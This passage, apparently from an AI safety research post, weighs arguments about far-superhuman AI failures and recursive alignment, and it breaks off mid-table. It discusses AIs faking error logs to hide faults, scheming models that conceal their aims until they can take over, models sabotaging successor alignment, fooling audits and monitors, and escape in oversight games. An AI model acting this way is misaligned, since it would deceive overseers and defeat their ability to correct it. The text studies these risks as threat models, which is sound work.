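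Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AIs. They doubt that the second firm would have a big advantage, because long-term strategy depends on events that nobody can predict, so extra intelligence helps less. As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, where chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

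Christiano thought this was the weakest part of the essay. He noted that executives also need experience and abilities that such tests don't measure, and that companies don't always pick the best candidate. He added that executives are unusually clever and well paid, which suggests that their ability matters. AI Impacts suspects that extra intelligence helps less in chaotic settings, but thinks people with narrow AIs probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence, because it would still have some advantage.

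Christiano's main objection was that developers could create long-term goals without meaning to. Suppose that a company trains an AI to write good code and judges the code by how well it seems to run. The process goes wrong in four steps:

1. The training favours good code, but it also favours code that hides evidence of trouble, for example by faking the logs that record errors.
2. The company discovers some of the tampering weeks later, perhaps because customers complain.
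3. It labels those cases as mistakes and trains the AI on them.
4. The AI learns either not to tamper, or not to tamper in any way that the company will ever discover.

An AI that has learned the second lesson plans ahead for as long as the company might keep checking. Training could also produce such AIs through selection. Suppose 5% of the AIs have long-term goals and never give themselves away, while the other 95% take every short-term chance to tamper. If the company catches and discards 90% of the tamperers in each round, AIs with long-term goals make up 34% of those left after one round and 84% after two.

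A commenter objected that people would surely discover some tampering and be alarmed, and that companies don't knowingly employ staff who falsify records. Christiano agreed that AIs wouldn't be very good at tampering until training made them good at it. But he thought companies could usually fix a visible problem quickly with more training, and that competition would push them to do so without asking what the AI had actually learned. In 2022 he guessed there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

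If Christiano is right, an AI with superhuman ability at short tasks and only ordinary ability at long ones could cause a catastrophe. That failure would then be a near-term one and shouldn't count for less. But he agreed with Barak and Edelman that deliberately building AIs for narrow, short tasks could significantly delay when misalignment becomes fatal, though not indefinitely. The delay would support the third premise by giving people more time with useful AIs.

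### Would human-level AIs exist for years first?

In 2025 MIRI wrote that once an AI can do something at all, it far surpasses every human at it immediately or very soon afterwards. Go is the best example, because within about a year Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A critic replied that the claim was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, where AIs spent years within the human range. A MIRI supporter agreed that the claim was exaggerated and proposed a milder one, that within a handful of years of an AI becoming competitive with people, they usually can't compete with it.

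The critics thought this change affected the whole argument, because people would face far-superhuman AIs in a very different world if AIs about as good as people at most work had already existed for several years. One critic thought that a three-year gap would make a takeover about three times less likely. MIRI's side answered that nobody can predict with much confidence what such a period would look like, and that people who plan to take advantage of it end up understating the danger. Another critic defended a more modest estimate, that AIs would be very helpful for safety work for at least six months to a year before the situation got out of control.

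The value of c would be quite different for a six-month window than for a three-year one, so measurements of progress matter. In its January 2026 update, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Neither trend shows a sudden leap to far-superhuman ability, which supports the first premise.

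But gradual progress can still be fast. Suppose an AI can do tasks that take people 11 hours, and the important threshold is tasks that take 2,000 hours, or a working year. In a discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, his 2025 response to the book, Barak assumed that the length of tasks AI can do quadruples roughly every year. At that rate, the AI would reach the threshold in about 3.7 years. If the length doubled every 89 days, it would take about 1.8 years.

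The rate could also increase if AIs do more of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is only rough evidence. It suggests that the help assumed in the third premise may arrive soon, but that help could also leave less time to use it.

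### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares say their concern doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff, because however slowly AI improves, people will at some point have an AI that could take over if it tried, and they can't learn from a failure that kills them. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, defines the first critical try as the first time AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A single AI might have this power, or several might have it only together. He thinks people can prevent any single AI from having it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to that AI. Stopping AIs from ever having it, alone or together, is harder if superhuman AIs work throughout the economy.

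In an exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky compared the problem to raising a dragon in a city. A baby dragon can't burn the city down, so its owners can safely study it and correct its behaviour. They then have to predict from this how the adult will behave, and they face this problem whether the dragon grows up in a day or in ten years. He supposed that 24 things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. The owners see early signs of 12 of the changes and imagine another 6, but they are unprepared for the other 6.

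Whether those 6 are fatal depends on how dangerous each one is. If each independently has a 10% chance of defeating the owners' precautions, the chance that at least one does is 47%. If each has a 1% chance, the combined chance is about 6%.

Shlegeris accepted that people will have to rely on evidence from safer AIs, but he denied that this shows their methods will probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, although nobody tested it there. A car company crashes a few cars and trusts the results for the rest because they are nearly identical. Such evidence is useful unless the untested situation differs in a way that affects the result. He agreed that the most worrying difference is that a misaligned AI may behave well because it can't yet take over. But if the AI isn't working against its developers, he saw no particular reason for their methods to fail just when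 it becomes able to take over.

Christiano had earlier drawn a similar distinction. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn something useful beforehand from experiments and failures.

The first critical try is a weaker objection to discounting than it seems. If lessons from weaker AIs don't carry over to far-superhuman ones, lessons from today's AIs, which are weaker still, will carry over even less. That lowers r for experiments done now and favours either theoretical work that doesn't depend on any AI's level of ability or, as MIRI recommends, not building such an AI until people understand it much better. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky worries that people don't yet have the simple, robust methods that a mature science eventually finds, though he doesn't claim that alignment would be impossible if they had 100 years. He notes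 that neural network researchers took decades to replace one complicated component with a much simpler one that worked better. That example supports the third premise, provided there are decades to spare.

### Forgetting the brakes

Some researchers expect alignment to be about as hard as building the steam engine, which took a lot of engineering but no miracles. In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Dickens argues that this wouldn't be very reassuring. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, which steam pumps had never needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Steam engineers could fix such mistakes in the next model, but Dickens asks readers to imagine building Cugnot's vehicle if any serious mistake would kill them.

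He describes a company that aligns an AI not quite powerful enough to kill everyone, then scales it up to superintelligence. Its alignment methods fail in ways that a little tinkering would fix, but the new AI is clever enough to pass the old tests and escape first. He puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods do carry over, though he describes that figure as off-the-cuff.

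Commenters pointed out that this assumes a jump like the one from a pump to a vehicle. If developers use current approaches, a superintelligence might be a larger version of models they had already trained many times. That would be like building a series of steam carts, each slightly faster than the last, where a cart at walking pace would have shown the need for brakes. One commenter also noted that new problems could appear at any step, though they are not likely to appear at every step.

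Dickens's example still shows when it is least safe to discount failures that need far-superhuman intelligence. New problems tend to appear when a system starts doing a new kind of thing, and there may be no gradual way to take over the world.

### Many chances or only one

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because they divide AI into a "before" and an "after". He expects AIs to take on responsibility gradually, doing the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager. If they are misaligned, he expects increasingly large failures along the way. People might explain those failures away and end in catastrophe, but they would have missed many chances to avoid it rather than just one.

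In the book, Sable turns dangerous after running for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs. Barak doesn't believe an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after such a run. He thinks a method can get worse as AIs grow, but that developers could see this if they kept measuring.

A commenter replied that sudden deterioration is common when something optimises hard against a measure, as Turner's actor does against its grader. Barak accepted that things can get worse with scale and thinks today's alignment methods won't be enough for much stronger AIs; he claims only that people will get warnings.

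Yudkowsky answered that there is still a first critical try even if progress is continuous. Another commenter thought that current methods make failures rarer without necessarily limiting their size. If so, a far larger failure could follow a long run of small ones.

Barak's position supports counting these failures for less, because warnings would show later researchers which problems to work on and give them systems to study. But warnings help only if developers act on them. For this reason, one sceptic wanted companies to nearly eliminate failures on safety tasks their models were capable of doing before building stronger models. The sceptic saw little reason to trust methods on hard cases while they still failed on easy ones.

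### Superhuman in one field first

Barak also points out that AIs don't reach human level at everything at once. One skill may become superhuman years before another, so no single date separates human-level AI from far-superhuman AI. Whether a failure requires far-superhuman AI is therefore a poor test of whether work on it can wait. For example, breaking out of a secure data centre might require far-superhuman hacking ability but only average ability at everything else.

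How much this matters depends on whether a takeover needs one far-superhuman skill or several. Suppose there are five relevant skills, and each becomes far-superhuman at a random time in the next ten years, independently of the others. On average, the first does so after 1.7 years and the last after 8.3. If any one of them is enough for a takeover, the danger arrives much earlier than the five-year average for each skill would suggest. If a takeover needs all five, people have, on average, more than six years in which AIs are dangerous in some ways but can't yet take over.

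Barak leans towards the second view. He objects to treating a takeover as a single event, because it would involve several abilities that are likely to develop at different stages, and a willingness to resist correction and act in secret. But an AI that lacks one skill could make up for it with another, for instance by stealing money to hire people, so developers can't safely wait for its weakest skill to catch up.

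Uneven AI progress can also help defenders. If AIs become very good at finding security flaws before they get good at long-term planning, people could use them to repair important systems in time. The order in which AIs gain skills matters as much as the average speed of progress, and averaging the results of many tests hides that order.

### Flaws that start early and show late

The second premise is true of some failures only in a limited sense. A failure may be impossible in today's AIs even though its cause is already present. If an AI acquires a wrong goal in training but is too weak to gain anything by pursuing it, it may behave well for years. Similarly, a building with weak foundations may show no cracks until the tenth floor is added, but the best time to fix the foundations is before building the first. The discount should therefore depend on when people can still remove the cause,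 not on when the damage appears.

Barak doubts that such a flaw would stay hidden. He finds it very unlikely that one generation of AIs would hide its aims perfectly, while making mistakes at everything else, and leave the takeover to a later generation. If an AI has a 99.9% chance of hiding its aims each time it could give them away, the chance that it never slips in 10,000 such occasions is about 1 in 22,000. But an AI that works honestly until it has a chance of taking over may have few such occasions, and developers might mistake a slip for an ordinary error.

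In the discussion under Barak's post, Ryan Greenblatt, who had contributed to Shlegeris's list of reasons for assuming the worst, described a situation in which studying the problem would be hard. He agreed that people can probably learn about scheming AIs in advance, but asked what would happen if the following were all true:

- Above some level of ability X, scheming AIs can reliably wait without anyone detecting them.
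- Together, AIs could take over at a much higher level Y.
- The scheming AIs are allies, so an early one is content for a later one to take over.

Researchers could then study only schemers below X, but their methods would have to work up to Y. Schemers below X might also be unusual, since they hide badly. Those just below X would be more like the dangerous ones, but researchers would often miss them. Fewer visible signs of scheming might also only mean that models had become better at hiding it, as METR feared with cheating.

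Greenblatt called this situation relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible, and thought that even parts of it could cause serious trouble. He suggested that researchers might deliberately train schemers whose goals conflict, so that an early one would gain nothing by waiting for its successors. It might then take more risks, or reveal itself in exchange for a deal. This would require several different capable models, which are expensive to train, and he didn't think the field was on track to do the work in time if progress stayed as fast as he expected.

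## Can each generation of aligned AIs align the next?

The main reason for giving less weight to far-superhuman failures is that AIs will probably be doing most of the safety work by the time those failures can happen. People would then have to trust the AIs that help them. In recursive alignment, the most ambitious version of this plan, people align one generation of AIs, those AIs help to align a slightly more capable generation, and this continues up to superintelligence. The plan resembles a proof by induction:

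1. Base case: the first generation is aligned, and capable enough to help with alignment.
2. Step: if generation N is aligned, people and generation N can together align generation N+1.

If both statements are true, every generation is aligned, and nobody has to align an AI far cleverer than themselves. But unlike the step in a mathematical induction, this one might sometimes fail, so more generations mean more chances of failure.

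### From iterated amplification to automated researchers

Christiano's iterated amplification is an early version of the idea. It goes as follows:

1. Train a model, A₀, to imitate a person answering questions.
2. Let A₀ consult copies of itself. It splits a hard question into easier ones, passes these to the copies and combines their answers. The group is slower than a single model but can answer harder questions. This is amplification.
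3. Train a new model, A₁, to give the group's answers directly. This is distillation.
4. Repeat with A₁ in place of A₀.

If each model consults ten copies and the training is perfect, A₁ does the work of 11 people, A₂ the work of 111, and A₅ the work of 111,111. The supervisor in each round is a group of aligned models, so it can be more capable than the new model it trains, an advantage people lack when they judge a superhuman AI's work by themselves.

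However, one harmful answer can spread to all the answers that depend on it, as the research organisation FAR.AI points out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). If each of the 111,111 answers behind A₅ has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 10.5%.

In 2022, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed a less detailed plan: build a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI just aligned enough and capable enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. It wouldn't need to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas in parallel. The next year, he and Ilya Sutskever started a team at OpenAI to build such an AI and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. He discussed this plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).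 Leike said he didn't know how to align something vastly smarter than people, but thought aligning the next generation was a substantially easier problem.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith defends building an AI that can do alignment research before building a superintelligence. He argues that an aligned superintelligence could do this research at least as well as the best human experts, so building an AI that only does the research can't be harder than building the superintelligence. And if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also do it with help from such an AI.

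Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes a two-step plan in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025). Developers first create AIs as trustworthy and competent as the best human researchers, then direct them to solve the remaining problems. If 10,000 such AIs ran at ten times human speed, they would do as much work as 100,000 people.

Clymer also gives a version that starts with less trustworthy AIs. They only need to follow instructions on research tasks that take a person 12 months. They don't need to pass what he calls the "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would leave democratic institutions in charge when given absolute power. Developers ask these AIs to build an AI that follows instructions on 24-month tasks, and then ask that AI to build one they can trust in other fields, such as diplomacy.

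Many copies of a 12-month AI could supervise a 24-month one by splitting up the grading of its work, or by asking it forecasting questions about past events and keeping the answers hidden. Clymer calls the range of starting points from which this process succeeds a "basin of instruction following". Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a similar hope, a "Basin of Good Deference" in which the first AIs that people rely on improve their own alignment and wisdom.

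In a 2025 exchange with Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, a commenter argued by induction that an aligned AI N can help align AI N+1. The commenter reasoned that AI N+1 will be less capable than AI N for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early and preserve them. The commenter thought Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, showed that the base case works. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and that current models are quite well aligned, but said Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems. Leike, who now also works at Anthropic, similarly cautioned in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

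### How errors compound

If each step independently preserves alignment with probability q, alignment survives n steps with probability qⁿ. Over twenty steps, that probability is 0.82 if q is 0.99, 0.67 if q is 0.98 (a figure one of Clymer's commenters used as an example), and 0.36 if q is 0.95.

Treating the steps as independent may be too pessimistic. If one method works at every step or at none, and there is a 95% chance that it works, the chance of success after twenty steps is still 95%.

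Recursive alignment also relies on small steps being safer than large ones. Suppose that a single jump from human-level AI to superintelligence would preserve alignment with probability 0.2. Developers could split it into twenty equal steps, but how much this helps depends on how the risk changes with the size of a step:

| Risk of losing alignment | Risk per step | Chance of surviving twenty steps |
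|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the size of the step | 4% | 0.44 |
| Proportional to the square of its size | 0.2% | 0.96 |
| 5% for any step, however small | 5% | 0.36 |

If each step carries a fixed risk, splitting the path into more steps raises the total risk. Splitting also helps little if most of the danger lies at one point, such as when AIs first become able to take over, because one of the steps still has to cross that point.

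The calculation changes if people can repair a misaligned generation. Anthropic has described a repair process in which developers audit a model with several methods, look for the cause of any misalignment, rewind part of the training and try again. Suppose that an aligned generation has a misaligned successor 5% of the time, and that people repair alignment half the time at each step after that. In the long run, losses and repairs balance, so the share of aligned generations, a, satisfies

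0.05a = 0.5(1 − a)

which gives a = 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The result depends heavily on the chance of repair:

| Chance of repair at each step | Chance that generation 20 is aligned | Long-run share of aligned generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

Even with a 50% chance of repair, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty generations after the first is misaligned. If so, the plan works only if no misaligned generation prevents its own repair, and critics doubt this. If a misaligned generation has a 10% chance at each step of permanently blocking repair, the chance of a permanent block within twenty steps is about 14%.

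Hubinger mainly worries that a misaligned AI will sabotage safety research. People would probably ask it to help design its successor, so it could try to align the successor to itself and leave any takeover to it. Some sabotage might be as simple as reversing the sign of an experimental result. A defender of the plan replies that developers can cross-check results and set traps for saboteurs, so an AI would have to think hard to avoid detection, and the developers might notice that thinking. Hubinger also thinks developers might reliably detect misalignment without knowing how to fix it. If they trained against the detector, the model might only learn to fool it.

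### Does each step get harder?

Hubinger objected that AI capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one generation and the next keeps widening. A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index replied that whether the gap widens depends on the units, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Progress on that index looks roughly linear. Chess ratings work similarly, since a 400-point gap gives the stronger player odds of about 10 to 1 at any level.

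The commenter argued that METR's time horizons don't show a widening gap either. Suppose the horizon doubles with each generation. If AI N has a 50% chance of completing each half of a task, it has a 25% chance of completing the whole task, while AI N+1 has a 50% chance. These odds are the same for every generation and its successor. Hubinger answered that some tasks don't divide into halves like this, and that supervising a smarter system may be one of them.

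No index measures how hard it is for one AI to supervise the next, so the choice of units doesn't settle the question. Clymer expects the difficulty to stay roughly level, since more capable AIs also put more work into supervision. If superintelligences one day build structures around stars, slightly weaker superintelligences will be able to check their work, even though people won't.

One of his commenters thought that new abilities create new kinds of alignment problem. Teaching a model to notice when it is inventing facts doesn't do much to stop it flattering people. The commenter compared this to computer security, where engineers fix old holes but new features create more, so the total never gets close to zero. If so, a method's success with one generation may be little evidence that it will work on the next, and developers can't assume that q stays at 0.99.

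### Is the first helper already too dangerous?

Yudkowsky doubted the base case in an exchange with Christiano in 2018. He thought a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years, so the first AI in the chain would have to be very clever and therefore dangerous. Gradient descent would have to align it, and he expected the result to have strange exceptions in its behaviour. Unlike gradient descent, such an AI wouldn't be a neutral tool for training its successor. He was also suspicious of long chains of steps, and argued that people built aeroplanes by learning enough aerodynamics to build one directly, not by joining birds into larger and larger platforms.

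Christiano replied that the recursion doesn't have to work on the first try, because developers can run many experiments on smaller systems whose failure isn't catastrophic. He compared the process to writing a cryptography library, which takes effort to get working but can then protect messages against faster computers by running the same algorithms with longer keys. He put the chance that alignment would scale this way at more than one in three, and believed Yudkowsky put it below one in ten.

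In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the objection that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem, and would admit this if honest, while an AI clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. Clymer answers that no single AI has to outdo humanity's geniuses. As a group, thousands of AIs that can each do a year's research might be cleverer than any genius, but he asks why copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. He also asks why an AI that follows instructions on one-year research tasks in training would stop doing so on similar tasks afterwards.

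A commenter suggested that the first helper could be dangerous because an AI that can do a year of original research can probably reason about anything, including why it is doing the research and what it could do instead. Clymer accepts that such AIs might scheme against their developers but thinks they also might not. His answer weakens the claim that the first helper must be dangerous, but doesn't establish that it will be safe.

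### Is checking research easier than doing it?

Carlsmith sorts the ways that automating alignment research could fail by how far the developers get:

1. No AI can do alignment research as well as the best human experts before people lose control. He finds this unlikely, since AIs able to take control could probably do such research too, and would eventually need it to align their own successors.
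2. AIs can do it, but developers can't get the work out of them safely. The AIs might be scheming, or the developers might have too few examples to train them on, put in too little effort or be unable to tell good research from bad.
3. The AIs do good research, but too little of it, because the developers run out of time or don't provide enough staff and computing power.
4. No amount of research at that level is enough. People would then have to refrain from building superintelligence, or find ways to enhance human researchers.

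Leike pays most attention to the problem of telling good research from bad. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. In mathematics, for example, checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

Critics reply that an AI trained to write proposals that look good to a reviewer may learn to fool the reviewer, as Turner's actor fools its grader. One critic illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible texts looked like promising alignment proposals and 2^100 of those would work, a promising text chosen at random would have about one chance in 10^30 of working.

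A defender pointed out that the same count applies to proposals written by people, which are sometimes good. As with the counting arguments about AI goals, the count gives a probability only if proposals are picked at random. But people trust a colleague's proposal partly because they know she was trying to get it right. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. Reviewers need to know more about the AI that wrote the research when they can learn less from the research itself.

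How much reviewers can learn depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith finds progress easiest to judge when a single number measures it, such as a model's error rate. Experimental research requires more judgement, but people have a good record of evaluating it in physics and biology, and he thinks much alignment research is experimental. Conceptual research, such as a new theory of agency or an overall argument that a system is safe, is hardest to judge when it makes no testable predictions. People can then only think and argue about it, as philosophers have long done while still disagreeing about a great deal.

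Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experimental research will be enough to produce the first trustworthy AI researcher. Automated experimenters could then test ways of checking conceptual work, for example by studying whether AI critics help people spot bad arguments. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve many of these evaluation problems, because the same problems arise in their work in other sciences and on AI capabilities.

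Checking may still take up much of the time that automation saves. If reviewing a result takes a researcher a third as long as producing it herself, AI help can make her at most three times faster. A commenter on *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* guessed that the overall speedup was unlikely to exceed about threefold, because AIs are already good at hiding errors and skilled reviewers are scarce.

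Yudkowsky and another critic, John Wentworth, also worry that people who don't know how to align a powerful AI may train AIs to repeat their mistakes in alignment research. Clymer summarises this worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out" in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*. His forecasting questions avoid the problem where the right answer already exists and developers can hide it from the AI, but nobody knows whether a given method will work on a superintelligence.

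### Helpers that the main system can fool

Even an aligned helper may be easy to fool. FAR.AI considers alignment schemes in which a helper AI trains or checks a main system, and asks whether the main system could exploit the helper's mistakes and whether it would have any reason to. Several of the schemes are forms of scalable oversight, in which weaker supervisors, often with AI help, judge the work of stronger systems. FAR.AI's ratings, which it calls subjective, include:

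| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned model of human ratings | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Iterated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A model has a strong incentive to exploit its helper's weaknesses when the helper's verdict is also the model's reward. In iterated amplification, by contrast, a model has a reason to avoid asking its copies questions that would make them fail. But it knows its own weaknesses well, so it is also very capable of exploiting them in its copies.

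Even when an auditing tool doesn't supply the reward, developers may select for models that fool it if they keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose an audit passes every aligned model and misses 10% of misaligned ones. If half the attempts are misaligned, 9% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If 90% of attempts are misaligned, the figure rises to 47%. A model that passes after a long run of failures therefore deserves less trust than one that passes on the first try.

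FAR.AI thought more capable helpers might not be much harder to fool, since even a superhuman Go program lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it. In 2023 it estimated a 20% chance that developers would solve this problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it later, and a 35% chance that they never would. It was most hopeful about methods that work even when the helper can be exploited. It was less concerned about such weaknesses in an aligned final system, because that system might be able to fix them.

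These estimates are rough, but they show that for the step to work, generation N must be both aligned and able to resist manipulation by its successor. The commenter who stated the induction hoped to avoid such manipulation by instilling values in the successor while it is still weaker than generation N. That would help only if the values survived the rest of training.

### Will there be time to use the help?

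*Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* argues that AIs will speed up capabilities research before they can do much for alignment, because progress on capabilities is easier to specify and measure. It also predicts that most companies will use any spare time to build stronger AIs. A commenter replied that this is also a reason to start automating alignment research as soon as possible. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of evaluating research will slow capabilities work too, but he still wants companies to limit how fast they advance, because doing all the safety research during an explosion in AI abilities would be extremely dangerous.

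Barak expects AI to help a lot but doubts the help will come at a convenient time. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues against the plan of building an "AI scientist", having it solve alignment and only then releasing powerful AI. He gives two main reasons. AIs improve unevenly and many companies release them at once, so by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, other AIs will already be doing important work throughout society. He also expects safety to require many layers of protection rather than one brilliant idea.

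Some of those layers have to be in place before the AI scientist arrives. Finding a software flaw doesn't help much if there is no secure way to send users the fix. New practices also spread slowly. Researchers knew of weaknesses in the hash function MD5 in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak therefore wants companies to spend a constant and sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety, instead of leaving the problem for later. This is a strong argument against waiting for the AI scientist, but it doesn't rule out recursive alignment in which each generation improves the safeguards while the next is in development.

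### The first handover

In the 2025 exchange about MIRI's claim that AIs pass quickly through the human range, one critic imagined a company with AIs that were slightly better than the best human experts and almost perfectly aligned, even on tasks that are hard to check. The critic thought things would probably go well even if the company spent only 20% of its resources on safety and the rest on capabilities. In six months, the AIs might do as much safety work as 10,000 top experts could in 25 years. The critic thought things would go wrong only if takeoff was very fast or alignment was very difficult.

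The MIRI supporter replied that this begged the question by assuming that the first AIs were aligned. The critic accepted that they disagreed about how to align those first AIs, but thought it notable that the problem could mostly be reduced to aligning AIs of roughly human ability. The critic guessed that such AIs had about a 40% chance of scheming if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. Developers could directly study failures other than scheming and have several tries at fixing them.

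Let p be the probability that the first generation is aligned, and q the probability that each aligned generation aligns the next. The chance that the whole chain is aligned after n steps is pqⁿ. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.99, the chance is 0.49 after twenty steps. Raising q to 0.999 would increase it to 0.59, while raising p to 0.9 would increase it to 0.74. The chance can't exceed p, however reliable the later steps are, unless people can still repair a misaligned first generation.

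Recursion therefore moves most of the need for worst-case assurance to the first handover, when people begin to rely on AIs whose work they can no longer check independently. The adversary to plan for at that point is weaker than a superintelligence, and developers can test it, restrict it and compare its work with that of human experts. But they should plan for everything that thousands of fast copies of it could do together. They also need to be much surer than usual that it is aligned, because every later generation depends on it.

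Clymer thinks the handover requires less of an AI than absolute power would, because to betray its developers the AI would have to disobey instructions on a research task much like those in its training. But a misaligned AI has far more to gain from sabotaging the work of building a successor than from sabotaging its other tasks. A comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* describes an AI that plans to do its six-month tasks safely and then defect when asked to create the next generation. It suggests that developers might be able to detect that thought, and that detecting it is easier than predicting how an AI will behave in completely unfamiliar circumstances.

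The handover can also be gradual. Carlsmith's AI researchers could work under human supervision for a long time before what he calls "hand-off", when people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Developers could begin with experiments that people can check, and under strict controls they might get useful work of this kind from AIs they suspect of scheming. Carlsmith finds that option frightening and would use it only temporarily. Reviewers would still have to watch for the point where they could no longer tell good work from bad, because a company under pressure could pass that point without noticing.

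## What have experiments shown about AIs aligning stronger AIs?

Nobody has run a whole chain of AIs in which each generation aligns the next, so existing experiments test only parts of the induction. Most concern the step from one generation to the next. For that step to work, a weaker supervisor has to train good behaviour into a stronger model and notice if the model is working against it. The AIs in the chain also have to do whatever alignment research is still needed.

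### Weak teachers

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested sandwiching, a way to study the supervision of superhuman AI before such AI exists. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simple version in 2022. People who answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable language model did better than either the model or unaided people. The result was encouraging about human supervisors, but the model had no reason to mislead them.

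In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a weaker model. They trained a strong model on labels that a weak one had produced, mistakes included, and measured how much of the difference between the two the strong model made up:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. A student that only copies its teacher recovers none of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 81%, the student has recovered 70% of the gap.

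Burns and colleagues found that strong "student" models usually outperformed the weaker "teacher" models whose labels they were trained on, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. With a training objective that let the student disagree with its teacher, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It improved on its teacher much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

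The result supports the step because it shows that an imperfect supervisor can bring out abilities it lacks. But GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing and had probably already learned the right answers. A superhuman model's supervisors might also make consistent mistakes, which are easier to learn than a weak model's scattered ones. The model could then learn to give the answers its supervisors believe are right, like the human simulator in ARC's example.

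### Can a weaker AI catch a stronger one?

A supervisor also has to cope with a model that is trying to defeat it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". Each model played both roles and got a separate rating for each. The ratings work as they do in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

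p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. Skill at a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

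They then used the straight lines to estimate how often supervision would succeed if the final AI were 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability. The estimates assume the best number of intermediate steps:

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Guard | 13.5% |
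| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guard | 9.4% |

Supervision at this gap achieves almost nothing even in Debate, which has by far the highest success rate, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. As the gap widens further, success keeps falling in the other games and levels off near 50% in Debate.

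All four figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis beat the weakest Guards only about half the time, but the estimated win rate is 90%. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The straight line may therefore underestimate the Guard's chances in this game, although real attackers could make the Guard's job harder by hiding flaws across many files.

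### How many steps should there be?

Engels and colleagues also used the ratings to work out how many generations to put between the first supervisor and the final AI. Take the simplest case, in which a model's rating in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and h the Guard's head start, meaning its advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. If every step has to succeed, the probability of success is

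P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − h)/400)]^(−n)

For a total gap of 1,200 points, this gives:

| Guard's head start | 1 step | 3 steps | 7 steps | 20 steps | Risk in a step of almost no size |
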